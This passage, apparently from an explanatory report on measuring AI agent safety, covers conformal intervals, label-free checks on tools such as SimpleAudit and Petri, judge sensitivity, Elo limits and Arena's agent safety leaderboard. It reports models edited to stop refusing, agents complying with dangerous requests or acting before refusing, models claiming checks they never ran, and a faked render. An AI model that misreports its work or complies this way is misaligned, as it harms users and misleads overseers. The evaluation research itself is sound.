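They then built the intervals using split conformal prediction. For each of 27 calibration models, they divided the distance between its judge-based and human ratings by the bootstrap standard error of the judge-based rating. For a 90 per cent interval, they set q to the 26th smallest of the 27 ratios. A new model's interval is its judge-based rating plus or minus q times its own standard error. If the judge-based ratings were usually several standard errors away from the human ratings, q is large and the interval widens.

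For models outside the calibration set, the intervals contained the human rating 92 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. Their typical total width was between 74 and 143 points, compared with 132 to 261 points when the ratings came from plain wins and losses.

The guarantee holds only if the new model resembles a random draw from the same population as the calibration models. This may not be true of a new kind of agent, or an old one with new tools. The guarantee is also an average over models, so it may not hold for unusually cautious ones. The method needs at least nine calibration models with human safety ratings to give a finite 90 per cent interval, and at least 19 for a 95 per cent interval.

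## How can a safety comparison be checked without labels?

An evaluator with no answer key and no human safety ratings can still check whether the scores reflect a known difference in safety, whether they depend mainly on the systems being tested, and whether they stay the same when the test is repeated. This evaluator can't use conformal intervals, which require human safety ratings for at least nine other models.

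In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose these three checks and apply them to SimpleAudit, their tool for comparing chatbots. SimpleAudit is an alternative to an Elo rating. It scores each system separately and reports the differences instead of using pairwise votes, but the same checks work for both.

### How SimpleAudit works

SimpleAudit uses three language models. The auditor plays a user and probes the target, which is the model being tested, over several turns of conversation based on a written scenario. The judge then reads the conversation and gives it a grade s, from 0 for the most severe failure to 4 for the best result. For N scenarios,

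score = 100 / (4N) × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N)

The tool also reports the critical rate, the share of conversations graded 0. Grades of 4 and 0 produce the same score as two grades of 2, but only the first pair includes a critical failure.

The tool's validation used eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. The targets were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, and the auditors and judges were Qwen3.5 models with up to 122 billion. Each combination ran ten times.

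### A known difference in safety

Each target also had an "abliterated" version, a copy whose weights someone had edited so that it no longer refuses requests. A working safety score should be lower for this copy. The researchers measured the separation with the AUROC:

AUROC = P(a safe run scores higher than an abliterated run)

An AUROC of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. With the two larger models as auditors and judges, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 for every target. Since the AUROC is a kind of win rate, 0.89 corresponds to a lead of 363 Elo points.

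In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) found that original models refused six sensitive prompts nearly every time, while abliterated ones refused them at most 17 per cent of the time. This contrast is crude because two models that an evaluator is seriously considering will rarely differ that much.

Abliteration also changes more than refusals. Given the same evidence about Polish companies, Fafuła's abliterated models predicted a rising share price 7 to 12 percentage points more often than the originals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that models generally got worse at harmless reasoning tasks after a similar edit. Gautam and colleagues treat the two versions as equally capable, so some of the separation they found may come from differences unrelated to safety.

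Another way to create a contrast is to instruct a model to misbehave. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, did this for ten kinds of behavior to test a tool that measures how often a model shows a chosen trait. The tool separated the instructed model from the ordinary one in nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. When a contrast fails, the evaluator therefore has to read the transcripts before concluding that the tool is at fault.

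Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, tested agents that use tools to handle customer-service requests, though they measured task success rather than safety. They ran one agent in 12 configurations and deliberately impaired four of them, for example by allowing too few steps. A language-model judge that was given the tool calls scored all four below the other eight. But people who rated their satisfaction with the conversations rated one impaired configuration above seven of the eight unimpaired ones, even though it completed none of its tasks.

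A judge that passes such a test can still rank similar agents wrongly. When Bodhwani and colleagues compared 25 agents, the judge that had passed preferred the less successful agent in 31 per cent of pairs whose success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other. For pairs further apart, it did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Averaging four judges did not reduce the 31 per cent error rate, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

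An evaluator could test an Elo rating by copying mailbox agent A, removing the copy's instruction to ask before deleting, and entering the copy in the comparisons without telling the judges. The original would have to win at least 21 of 30 decisive comparisons for a significant result. The evaluator could then plant the fault in fewer tasks to find the smallest number at which the rating still detects it. The table assumes that judges always notice the fault and otherwise choose at random.

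| Tasks with the planted fault | Expected wins for the original | Elo gap | Comparisons needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 points | 29 |
| 20% | 60% | 70 points | 194 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 points | about 780 |

If the original wins less often than this, the judges are missing the fault or rewarding something else. The evaluator should leave the copy out of the published fit, because adding a reckless agent can reverse the order of the others.

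Another useful check is to enter one agent twice under different names. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* includes this kind of test for tools that look for differences between models. The tools should find none when the models are identical.

A judge needs to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, and change it when an edit changes the correct answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both by editing scientific claims and asking seven language models whether each claim went beyond its evidence. The models kept their verdict about 95 per cent of the time when the correct answer stayed the same, but changed it only 32 per cent of the time when the correct answer changed.

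### Targets, auditors and judges

A score could separate safe from unsafe models and still depend heavily on who ran the test. Gautam and colleagues therefore modelled each score as the sum of a target effect, an auditor effect and a judge effect, plus whatever was left over. For each factor f they calculated

partial η² = SS_f / (SS_f + SS_residual)

where SS_f is the variation that the factor explains, measured as a sum of squares, and SS_residual is the variation that none of the three explains.

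The values were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. They need not add up to 1 because each factor has its own denominator. In sums of squares, the target explained 2.7 times as much variation as the auditor and 3.3 times as much as the judge.

The abliterated copies contributed to the target's share, but the target still came first among the safe models alone. The values there were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69, but the intervals for the target and auditor overlapped slightly.

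Reporting the differences between models' scores cancels out a judge's general strictness, as pairwise voting does, but changing the auditor can still change those differences. With GPT-5 as auditor, all the safe models did badly and their scores were close together. In Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, Michael Riegler, one of the researchers, calls this a "Goldilocks problem" because a weak auditor finds too few faults and a very strong one makes every model fail.

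More seriously, small judges missed more of the failures that GPT-5 rated critical or high in severity. The critical-miss rate is the share of conversations with such failures that another judge passed or rated low in severity. It was 44 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter judge and about 10 per cent for the two largest local judges. When GPT-5 judged the conversations again, it missed 4 per cent of the failures it had found earlier. These rates measure agreement with GPT-5, whose verdicts are not ground truth.

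### Twelve wordings for one judge

The same judge can produce different results if the evaluator rewords its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six chatbots' responses to 400 requests from HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same responses under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the version, it graded between 13.3 and 37.5 per cent of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful.

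The rankings were more stable. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.89 between versions. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but some in the middle did not. GLM-5 gave harmful responses more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording (7.9 against 5.8 per cent) but less often under another (15.0 against 16.8 per cent). In a second experiment that also varied the judge model, the average τ was 0.74.

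Zhang's figures also show that a judge's strictness does not always cancel out. DeepSeek's harmful rate was 10 percentage points above GPT-4.1's under one wording and 32 points above under another. A stricter judge rejects more borderline responses, and DeepSeek probably gave more of them. Copyright requests seem to account for most of this. Harmful rates for those requests moved by up to 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording was best.

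### Swapping judges in an Elo rating

In a pairwise vote, a judge may still favor particular agents. SimpleAudit's calculation has no term for this, so any favoritism ends up in the residual. Bodhwani and colleagues found that, compared with GPT-5.5 as a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 favored Claude agents over other agents by 0.75 points on a 7-point scale. The two judges' overall rankings still had a correlation of 0.92.

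An evaluator can look for favoritism by having each judge vote on the same runs and fitting a separate set of ratings to each judge's votes. In this invented example, every set averages 1,000.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Judge 2 | 1,060 | 920 | 1,020 |
| Average | 1,080 | 960 | 960 |

The squared distances of the six ratings from 1,000 add up to 30,400. If both judges had given each agent its average rating, the total would have been 19,200, so differences between the agents account for 63 per cent of the variation. The other 37 per cent is disagreement between the judges, including some sampling noise. Both judges rank A first but disagree about the order of B and C, so the evaluator should report that order as undecided. The same calculation can be used to compare different wordings of the judge's instructions.

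In arenas for agents, the person or program that sets the tasks and plays the user has a role similar to an auditor's. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced the model that played the customer, the correlation between the judge's ranking and actual task success fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. Their customers wanted help, though, and the choice of model may well matter more when it plays an auditor trying to provoke failures.

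### Repeating the test

Gautam and colleagues also checked how much SimpleAudit's scores vary between runs. They drew smaller sets from the ten runs and measured how far each set's average was from the average of all ten. For safe models, the mean absolute deviation was 8.3 points for a single run and 0.9 points for nine. They concluded that ten runs are enough for scores to settle within about a point.

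That conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs are also part of the ten-run average. Leaving out one run moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from it, so 8.3 points becomes 0.9. Any scoring tool would show the same ninefold drop, however noisy it was. The useful figure is 8.3, which implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for a ten-run average if the noise follows a bell curve.

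A better check for an Elo rating is to run the agents again on the same tasks, collect a second batch of votes, refit the ratings and compare the two results. With 100 decisive votes per batch and two evenly matched agents, voting noise alone could make the two estimates of their gap differ by up to about 96 points. A larger difference would suggest that something else had changed, such as the judge model or a tool.

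Checking a safety comparison requires running the agents again, because repeating only the judgments could make an unstable result look reliable. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score when it judged the same transcript repeatedly. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 varied. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Both coding studies measured skill rather than safety.

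### The same checks on Petri

Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025 to search for worrying behavior in language models. An auditor model simulates situations, and a judge scores the transcripts on 38 qualities. Gautam and colleagues tested version 2.0 without its measures against test awareness. Anthropic has since released version 3.0 and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

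The table shows results for three of the 38 qualities.

| Quality | AUROC | Partial η², target | Partial η², auditor or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 0.99–1.00 | 0.20 | at most 0.16 |
| Unprompted bizarre behavior | 0.39–0.83 | about 0.5 | under 0.03 |
| Admirable | not reported | 0.20 | 0.26 |

"Concerning" passed all three checks. The "unprompted bizarre behavior" score depended strongly on the target, but it reflected the model's size rather than its safety. The "admirable" score depended at least as much on the judge as on the target. Only ten of the 38 qualities changed clearly when refusals were removed, and 13 never registered anything.

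The checks can therefore identify bad measures as well as good ones. Someone designing a pairwise vote could use them to choose the question, for example by testing whether "Which run was more concerning?" separates a known-bad agent from the others better than "Which run was better?" does.

### Borealis or Gemma?

The researchers then used SimpleAudit to compare Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3, a choice that a Norwegian public agency might face. They tested both at four sizes on 36 scenarios, ten times each. At the largest size, Borealis scored 43.7 out of 100 and failed critically in 15.3 per cent of conversations, while Gemma scored 37.6 and failed critically in 22.8 per cent. The table breaks down the differences, in percentage points.

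| Scenarios | Borealis's lead in score | Borealis's critical rate minus Gemma's |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.0 | −7.5 |
| Healthcare | +8.2 | −9.0 |
| Public sector | +8.2 | −12.0 |
| Safety | +5.0 | −11.2 |
| Language | +1.6 | +3.8 |

On the language scenarios, Borealis had a better average than Gemma but more critical failures. At the next size down, Gemma did better on both measures in that category. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the safer model depends on the category and on how one measures risk.

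The language results are weak evidence for this. The published percentages imply eight language scenarios, or 80 conversations per model, so a difference of 3.8 points is three conversations. The evidence for Borealis's overall advantage is stronger, because it had 27 fewer critical failures in 360 conversations.

Another of their experiments shows more clearly how much the choice of scenarios matters. With a Qwen judge, Qwen3.5 27B led Gemma 3 27B by 16 points on Norwegian scenarios and by 62 on English ones.

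### A refusal counter would pass

A scoring tool that only counted refusals would separate the safe models from the abliterated ones. Its scores would depend mainly on the target and would probably be stable over repeated runs. But it would also give the highest possible score to a model that refused every request.

Gautam and colleagues say that passing the checks does not show that a score measures real-world safety. Experts in the field still have to decide whether the scenarios cover the right dangers. The researchers also suggest testing the checks on deliberately bad scoring tools to see whether the checks reject them.

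The paper's own validation used only eight scenarios and conversations without tools, so it did not test whether a judge can spot a harmful action in the middle of a long agent run. The targets, auditors and judges were all Qwen3.5 models, which may share blind spots. Contrasts based on refusals also provide little evidence about an agent that accepts a legitimate request and then carelessly deletes a lease.

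Researchers could test the judge directly against human labels. In the Manifund funding proposal *SimpleAudit*, two of the tool's developers plan to have people label 500 conversations, with two labels for each. They think it plausible that language-model judges, especially cheap or local ones, will agree poorly with people about how severe a failure is.

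## Can a relative rating show that an agent is safe enough?

A rating could pass all of those checks and still show only how an agent compares with the others rated. A mailbox owner wants to know whether the agent makes dangerous mistakes rarely enough to be given access to the mail. An agent has absolute adequacy if it is safe enough for a stated use, regardless of how safe other systems are. An agent that fails on 1 per cent of clean-ups may be adequate for someone who uses it twice a year and keeps backups, but a company that runs it on 10,000 mailboxes a night would find about 100 damaged mailboxes every morning.

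### The same gap at any level of safety

The difficulty remains even with a perfect judge. Suppose agents A and B fail on shares f_A and f_B of their tasks, and their failures are independent. When exactly one of them fails, the judge always prefers the other. When both fail or neither does, the judge declares a tie, and the evaluator leaves it out. Then, on any task,

P(judge prefers A) = (1 − f_A) × f_B

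P(judge prefers B) = f_A × (1 − f_B)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds that A wins a decisive comparison:

odds for A = [f_B / (1 − f_B)] / [f_A / (1 − f_A)]

An agent's failure odds are f / (1 − f), so A's odds of beating B equal B's failure odds divided by A's. If A fails on 1 per cent of tasks and B on 2 per cent, the ratio is 2.02 and A leads by 122 Elo points. If they fail on 33 and 50 per cent respectively, the ratio is 2.03 and A leads by 123 points.

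| A fails, B fails | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Tie, both safe | Tie, both fail | Gap without ties | Gap with ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2% | 1.98% | 0.98% | 97.02% | 0.02% | 122 points | 3 points |
| 33%, 50% | 33.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% | 16.5% | 123 points | 60 points |
| 98%, 99% | 1.98% | 0.98% | 0.02% | 97.02% | 122 points | 3 points |

These votes fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Each agent's strength is minus the logarithm of its failure odds, plus a constant that no set of votes can determine. Adding the same amount to every strength divides every agent's failure odds by the same factor, so the ratings would not change if the failure odds of every agent on a leaderboard rose tenfold. More votes would only make the estimate of the 122-point difference more precise.

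Real judges also introduce errors. In *LCO*, for example, the Self-Defense agent failed far less often than the unmodified agent but scored only 0.38 against it.

### What the ties would recover

Keeping the ties recovers part of what is missing. If each tie counts as half a win, A's average score is

1/2 + (f_B − f_A) / 2

so the rating gap now depends on the difference between the two failure rates. This holds even if the failures aren't independent. It separates the first two rows of the table, with gaps of 3 and 60 points. But agents that fail on 50 and 51 per cent of tasks would also be 3 points apart.

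The third row shows a worse problem: agents that fail on 98 and 99 per cent of tasks produce exactly the same wins, losses and ties as agents that fail on 1 and 2 per cent. The judge declares a tie on 97 tasks in 100 whether both agents nearly always wreck the mailbox or nearly always leave it intact.

If the failures aren't independent, the votes are even weaker evidence of how safe each agent is. The 97 per cent of ties could then be any mixture of pairs where both agents were safe and pairs where both failed, so A's failure rate could lie anywhere from 1 to 98 per cent. The rating gap calculated without ties also changes. If A fails on 1 per cent of tasks and B on 2 per cent, but half of A's failures are on tasks that B also fails, the odds in A's favour become 1.5 to 0.5 and A leads by 191 points instead of 122.

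### Fixing the zero point with an anchor

One reply is to include an anchor, a reference system of known quality, and read the other ratings against it. If the evaluator knows the anchor's failure rate, the derivation runs backwards:

failure odds of A = failure odds of the anchor × 10^(−lead/400)

Suppose the anchor fails on 10 per cent of tasks and A leads it by 200 points. A's failure odds are then 0.111 / 3.16 = 0.035, a failure rate of 3.4 per cent. With an interval of ±100 points around the lead, the failure rate would be between 1.9 and 5.9 per cent.

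The evaluator still needs a judge whose votes depend only on failures. Someone also had to label the anchor's runs to get the 10 per cent figure. Anyone who can label the anchor's runs can probably label A's, so this calculation mainly saves labor when labels are expensive and there are many agents.

The Remote Labor Index is a well-developed example of an anchored rating for agents, though it measures skill at paid work rather than safety. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Each project has a client's brief, input files and the work that a professional delivered. Evaluators then make two kinds of judgement:

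- For the automation rate, they compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.
- For the Elo rating, they compare two agents' work, with the professional's as a reference, and decide which is closer to completing the project. If both complete it, overall quality decides.

The researchers fix the professional's Elo rating at 1,000 and define the automation rate as the probability that an agent wins or ties against the professional. An agent's Elo rating therefore implies an automation rate under the usual formula. The table shows this implied rate beside the researchers' results from October 2025.

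| Agent | Elo | Automation rate | Rate implied by the Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 1,000 | – | – |
| Manus | 509 | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 436 | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 0.8% | 3.3% |

The ratings overstate how often a client would accept the work by a factor of about two to four, probably because almost all the comparisons between agents involved two failed pieces of work. The Elo fit uses one scale for succeeding and for coming closer to success than another failure, although these are different skills. ChatGPT agent also ranks third by Elo but fifth by automation rate. That difference may be chance, because its automation rate of 1.3 per cent represents three projects and Sonnet's 2.1 per cent represents five.

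Automation rates have risen a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a rate of 41.3 per cent for that model, compared with 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still defines the Elo rating but ranks agents by automation rate.

If a tie with the professional counted as a win, an acceptance rate of 41.3 per cent would correspond to an Elo of about 939. That is only 61 points below the professional's 1,000, but a client would reject 59 per cent of the agent's work. Even an agent rated 1,000 would fall short on half the projects, whereas the professional's work is acceptable on all of them by design. The anchor gives the scale a meaningful reference point, but an agent that matches its rating isn't necessarily as reliable.

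### A judge that ranks well and measures badly

The index also shows why a judge that can rank agents well may not measure their acceptance rates accurately enough. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge, itself an agent, that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. Its developers adjusted one threshold so that the judge matched the 3.3 per cent acceptance rate that people had given four earlier models, then used the judge on two newer models.

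| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the models correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking, but it accepted two to three times as much work as people did. One bathroom render from GPT-5.5 looked good because the agent had made it with an image generator, while the 3D model supposedly behind it was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the project file and inspect the geometry. The same weakness would matter more in a safety judge, which might rank mailbox agents correctly and still pass many of the runs in which a lease disappeared.

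People can struggle with absolute judgements too, and simple agreement figures may hide it. Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time on whether a client would accept the work, but only 56.9 per cent of the time on which of two agents did better, where guessing would give 33 per cent. The higher figure does not show that the absolute question is easier to judge, because almost all the work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5 per cent of the work at random would agree 95 per cent of the time. Similarly, evaluators of a mostly safe agent would often agree on "safe", but this would be little evidence that they can recognise the exceptions.

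### What could serve as an anchor for safety?

The closest equivalent to the professional's work would be a vetted run for each task, meaning a mailbox clean-up that people had checked from start to finish and found safe. An agent could only tie with or lose to this anchor on safety, so the anchor would have no finite rating. But if the judge counted only unsafe runs as losses, the share of comparisons an agent lost would be its failure rate. The evaluator could then measure an absolute quantity through pairwise votes, but would need one carefully checked run per task.

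People already accept human assistants, but a higher rating than an ordinary human doing the same job doesn't show that an agent is safe enough, because the agent may do far more work. Suppose a human assistant makes a serious mistake in one mailbox clean-up out of 200 and an agent in one out of 400, which puts the agent 121 points ahead. If the assistant cleans two mailboxes a day, they make a serious mistake about every hundred days. If the agent cleans 10,000 a day, it makes about 25 serious mistakes a day. The agent's mistakes may also share a cause. An attacker who finds a message that tricks one copy of the agent can send it to every mailbox the agent looks after, whereas a trick that works on one human assistant may not work on another.

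Another candidate is an earlier version of the agent that people already use. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI criticizes AI developers for usually describing their safeguards by comparing a model with its predecessor. Such a comparison can show that the new model is an improvement, but not whether it is secure by any common standard.

Conditions may also have changed since people accepted the predecessor. If the old version could only move messages to the trash and the new one can delete them permanently, the new one could be just as careful and still be less safe. Small losses can also accumulate. A developer might release each new version as long as it trails the last one by no more than 20 points, a gap too small for most tests to detect. After ten releases, the agent could be 200 points worse than the version people accepted, with more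 than three times the odds of failure. Comparing each new version with the original would prevent this drift, but it would not show that the original was safe enough.

### A "both unsafe" vote

The evaluator could instead let judges choose "both safe" or "both unsafe" in place of a tie. This would distinguish the first and third rows of the earlier table. Agents that fail on 1 and 2 per cent of tasks would almost never receive a "both unsafe" vote, while those that fail on 98 and 99 per cent would receive one on 97 per cent of tasks. With a perfect judge, A's failure rate is the share of tasks on which B won plus the share on which both were unsafe. This holds whether or not the agents' failures are independent.

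The extra votes help only if the evaluator publishes them. CoArena counts them as ordinary ties, so its published ratings don't distinguish them from other ties.

Real judges also create a gap in the count. Suppose A leaks one private message and B leaks fifty. Many judges will vote for A instead of choosing "both unsafe", although A failed. They may also prefer one of two safe runs because it was a little more careful. Imagine these results from 100 tasks:

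| Vote | Tasks |
|---|---|
| A safer | 50 |
| B safer | 20 |
| Both safe | 20 |
| Both unsafe | 10 |

Agent A failed on at least 10 tasks and possibly as many as 80, because nobody asked whether the winning or losing run in a decisive vote was acceptable. Asking the judge whether each run was acceptable would settle this, but the judge would then be labelling runs, which pairwise voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

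The label may not need a detailed rulebook, though. Mazeika and colleagues tried checklists for each project but found that work could satisfy the items and still fail professional standards, so they asked evaluators to judge the work as a reasonable client would. People can answer a similar absolute question about an agent, such as "Would a reasonable owner accept what this agent did to the mailbox?", without a list of forbidden actions. Their answers would still reflect their values, so the choice of judges would matter as much as before.

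### A written standard as a competitor

An evaluator who has a written minimum standard could enter it in the comparisons as if it were another agent. The judge would decide whether each run was better or worse than the standard requires. The standard would then receive a rating, and readers could see which agents were rated above it.

A rating above the standard's would be weak evidence that an agent is safe enough, because an agent with the same rating as the standard meets it on only half its tasks. If adequacy means meeting the standard 99.9 per cent of the time, the agent has to be rated 1,200 points above it. The Remote Labor Index suggests that the rating would also be a poor guide to how often an agent passes, because it depends partly on votes between agents. An agent that wins many comparisons against reckless rivals could rise further above the standard without meeting it any more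 often. The evaluator would do better to report the share of runs that met the standard.

The highest-ranked agent in a comparison can still fall short of a fixed standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index. This test measured skill, but the highest-rated of six mailbox agents could similarly fail to be safe enough.

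FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards sets minimum requirements for protection against misuse. It covers attempts to get dangerous help from a model, not an agent's carelessness with its owner's files. The standard lists the kinds of attack that a leading model should withstand using only defenses that other developers already run. An accompanying leaderboard ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way around their safeguards. That cost is an absolute measure, so a model's figure would stay the same if FAR.AI removed every other model from the list.

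FAR.AI stresses that clearing the floor does not certify a model as secure, but falling short of it is informative because other developers have already solved the problem. The floor is partly relative because it consists of defenses that peers have deployed. It can therefore be no more demanding than the best current practice, which might be inadequate.

### Arena's two ways of measuring safety

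Arena became known for pairwise votes on chatbots, but the agent safety leaderboard it published on December 3, 2026 reports how often agents comply with dangerous requests. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Arena took 735 such requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It tested fifteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on each request five times in a sandbox with no internet connection. Other models graded whether each run had actually helped with the request.

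| | Complied, share of all runs | Complied at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | about 15% | 28.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small (lowest) | 3.6% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.4% | – |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (highest) | 44.2% | 68.3% |

A perfect judge comparing the same runs would put Inkling 531 Elo points ahead of MiniMax. The gap would be the same if the two models complied in 0.1 and 2.1 per cent of runs, so it doesn't show how often either one helps with dangerous requests. MiniMax helped with nearly half of them, and Inkling, the safest model, helped in about 130 of its 3,675 runs, or 3.6 per cent. With these rates, a reader can begin to judge whether an agent is safe enough, which also depends on what the agent can do and who has access to it.

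MiniMax tends to comply repeatedly with some requests and never with others. If it had the same 44.2 per cent chance of complying with each request on every attempt, it would comply at least once in five attempts with 95 per cent of them, but the actual figure was 68.3 per cent. The second column is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep asking.

Agents also fail differently from chatbots. Runs that began with a tool call ended in compliance 26.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent for runs that began with text. In 29.5 per cent of cases, the agent acted once before refusing, so a judge who read only the final message would have seen a refusal.

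The leaderboard is a preview, and its conversations include no human follow-up. It does not cover closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, though 凤凰网科技 reports that Arena plans to test them with the same method.

Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, scores models on their behavior in real agent sessions. According to Arena, newer generations of models do better than older ones, with Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol near the top. But even leading models make serious mistakes, such as claiming to have run checks that they never ran. An index can therefore rise while serious failures continue, and a user needs to know how often they happen. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks the same kind of agents on skill, has the same limitation. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 1,487 points, 107 more than the next model, but neither number shows how often it gets a coding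 job right.

### What a failure rate leaves open

A measured failure rate also has limits, most seriously when a test finds no failures. If an agent's true failure rate is f, the chance that it completes 100 independent tasks without a failure is (1 − f)^100. This chance is above 5 per cent whenever f is below about 3 per cent, so a perfect record on 100 such tasks cannot rule out a true rate of nearly 3 per cent.

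| Tasks without a failure | Failure rate the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 735 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If an agent completes a set of tasks without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks. Showing that an agent fails on fewer than one task in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 tasks with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. Repeated runs on the same few mailboxes count for less than separate tasks because their results are not independent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.01 per cent would get through 100 tasks without a failure 99 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 per cent would do so 37 per cent of the time, although the gap between them is about 800 Elo points. Pairwise votes would not help to separate them if neither had failed, since a perfect judge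 would call every comparison a tie.

Rates also depend on the judge, often more heavily than rankings do. Suppose a judge misses 20 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe runs. For an agent that fails on 1 per cent of tasks, the judge will report

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. For an agent that fails on 2 per cent, it will report 3.6 per cent. The order is right, but most of the reported failures are false alarms. If people have labelled a sample of runs and measured the judge's two error rates, m for missed failures and e for false alarms, the evaluator can correct the result:

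true rate = (reported rate − e) / (1 − m − e)

When failures are rare, a small error in estimating e can change the corrected rate a lot. If e is really 2 per cent but the estimate from the sample is 2.5 per cent, the first agent's corrected rate is 0.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Someone also has to define a failure. In Zhang's experiment, rewording the judge's instructions nearly tripled one model's harmful rate, and a different definition of harm could change it further. A regulator's limit of 15 per cent therefore has no fixed meaning unless the regulator also specifies the judge and its instructions.

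Finally, a rate describes only the tasks in the test. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) warns that a score of 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index does not mean that AI will remove 41.3 per cent of jobs, because the index covers a restricted sample of projects. Similarly, an agent that refused all 735 of Arena's dangerous requests could still delete a mailbox when given a harmless one.

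### When a relative rating is enough

Some decisions don't require an absolute measure of safety. If two mailbox agents have both stayed within a failure limit suited to the intended use, the owner can choose between them by direct votes on which one is safer. The votes may reveal differences that the failure counts miss.

A comparison can also be enough if it includes every option the owner has, including keeping the present arrangement. An owner who will either stay with a human assistant or switch to agent A only needs to know which would do less damage. Judges should then compare a month of the assistant's work with a month of A's, because comparing single clean-ups would ignore how many more mailboxes the agent handles. The result holds only for that choice, so it doesn't apply to someone whose mailbox nobody currently touches.

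Developers can also use relative ratings to stop a release. If judges clearly find the new version's clean-ups less safe than the current version's, the developer has good reason to hold it back, even without knowing either version's failure rate. If judges find the new version safer, the developer still has to check how often it fails before letting it permanently delete mail.
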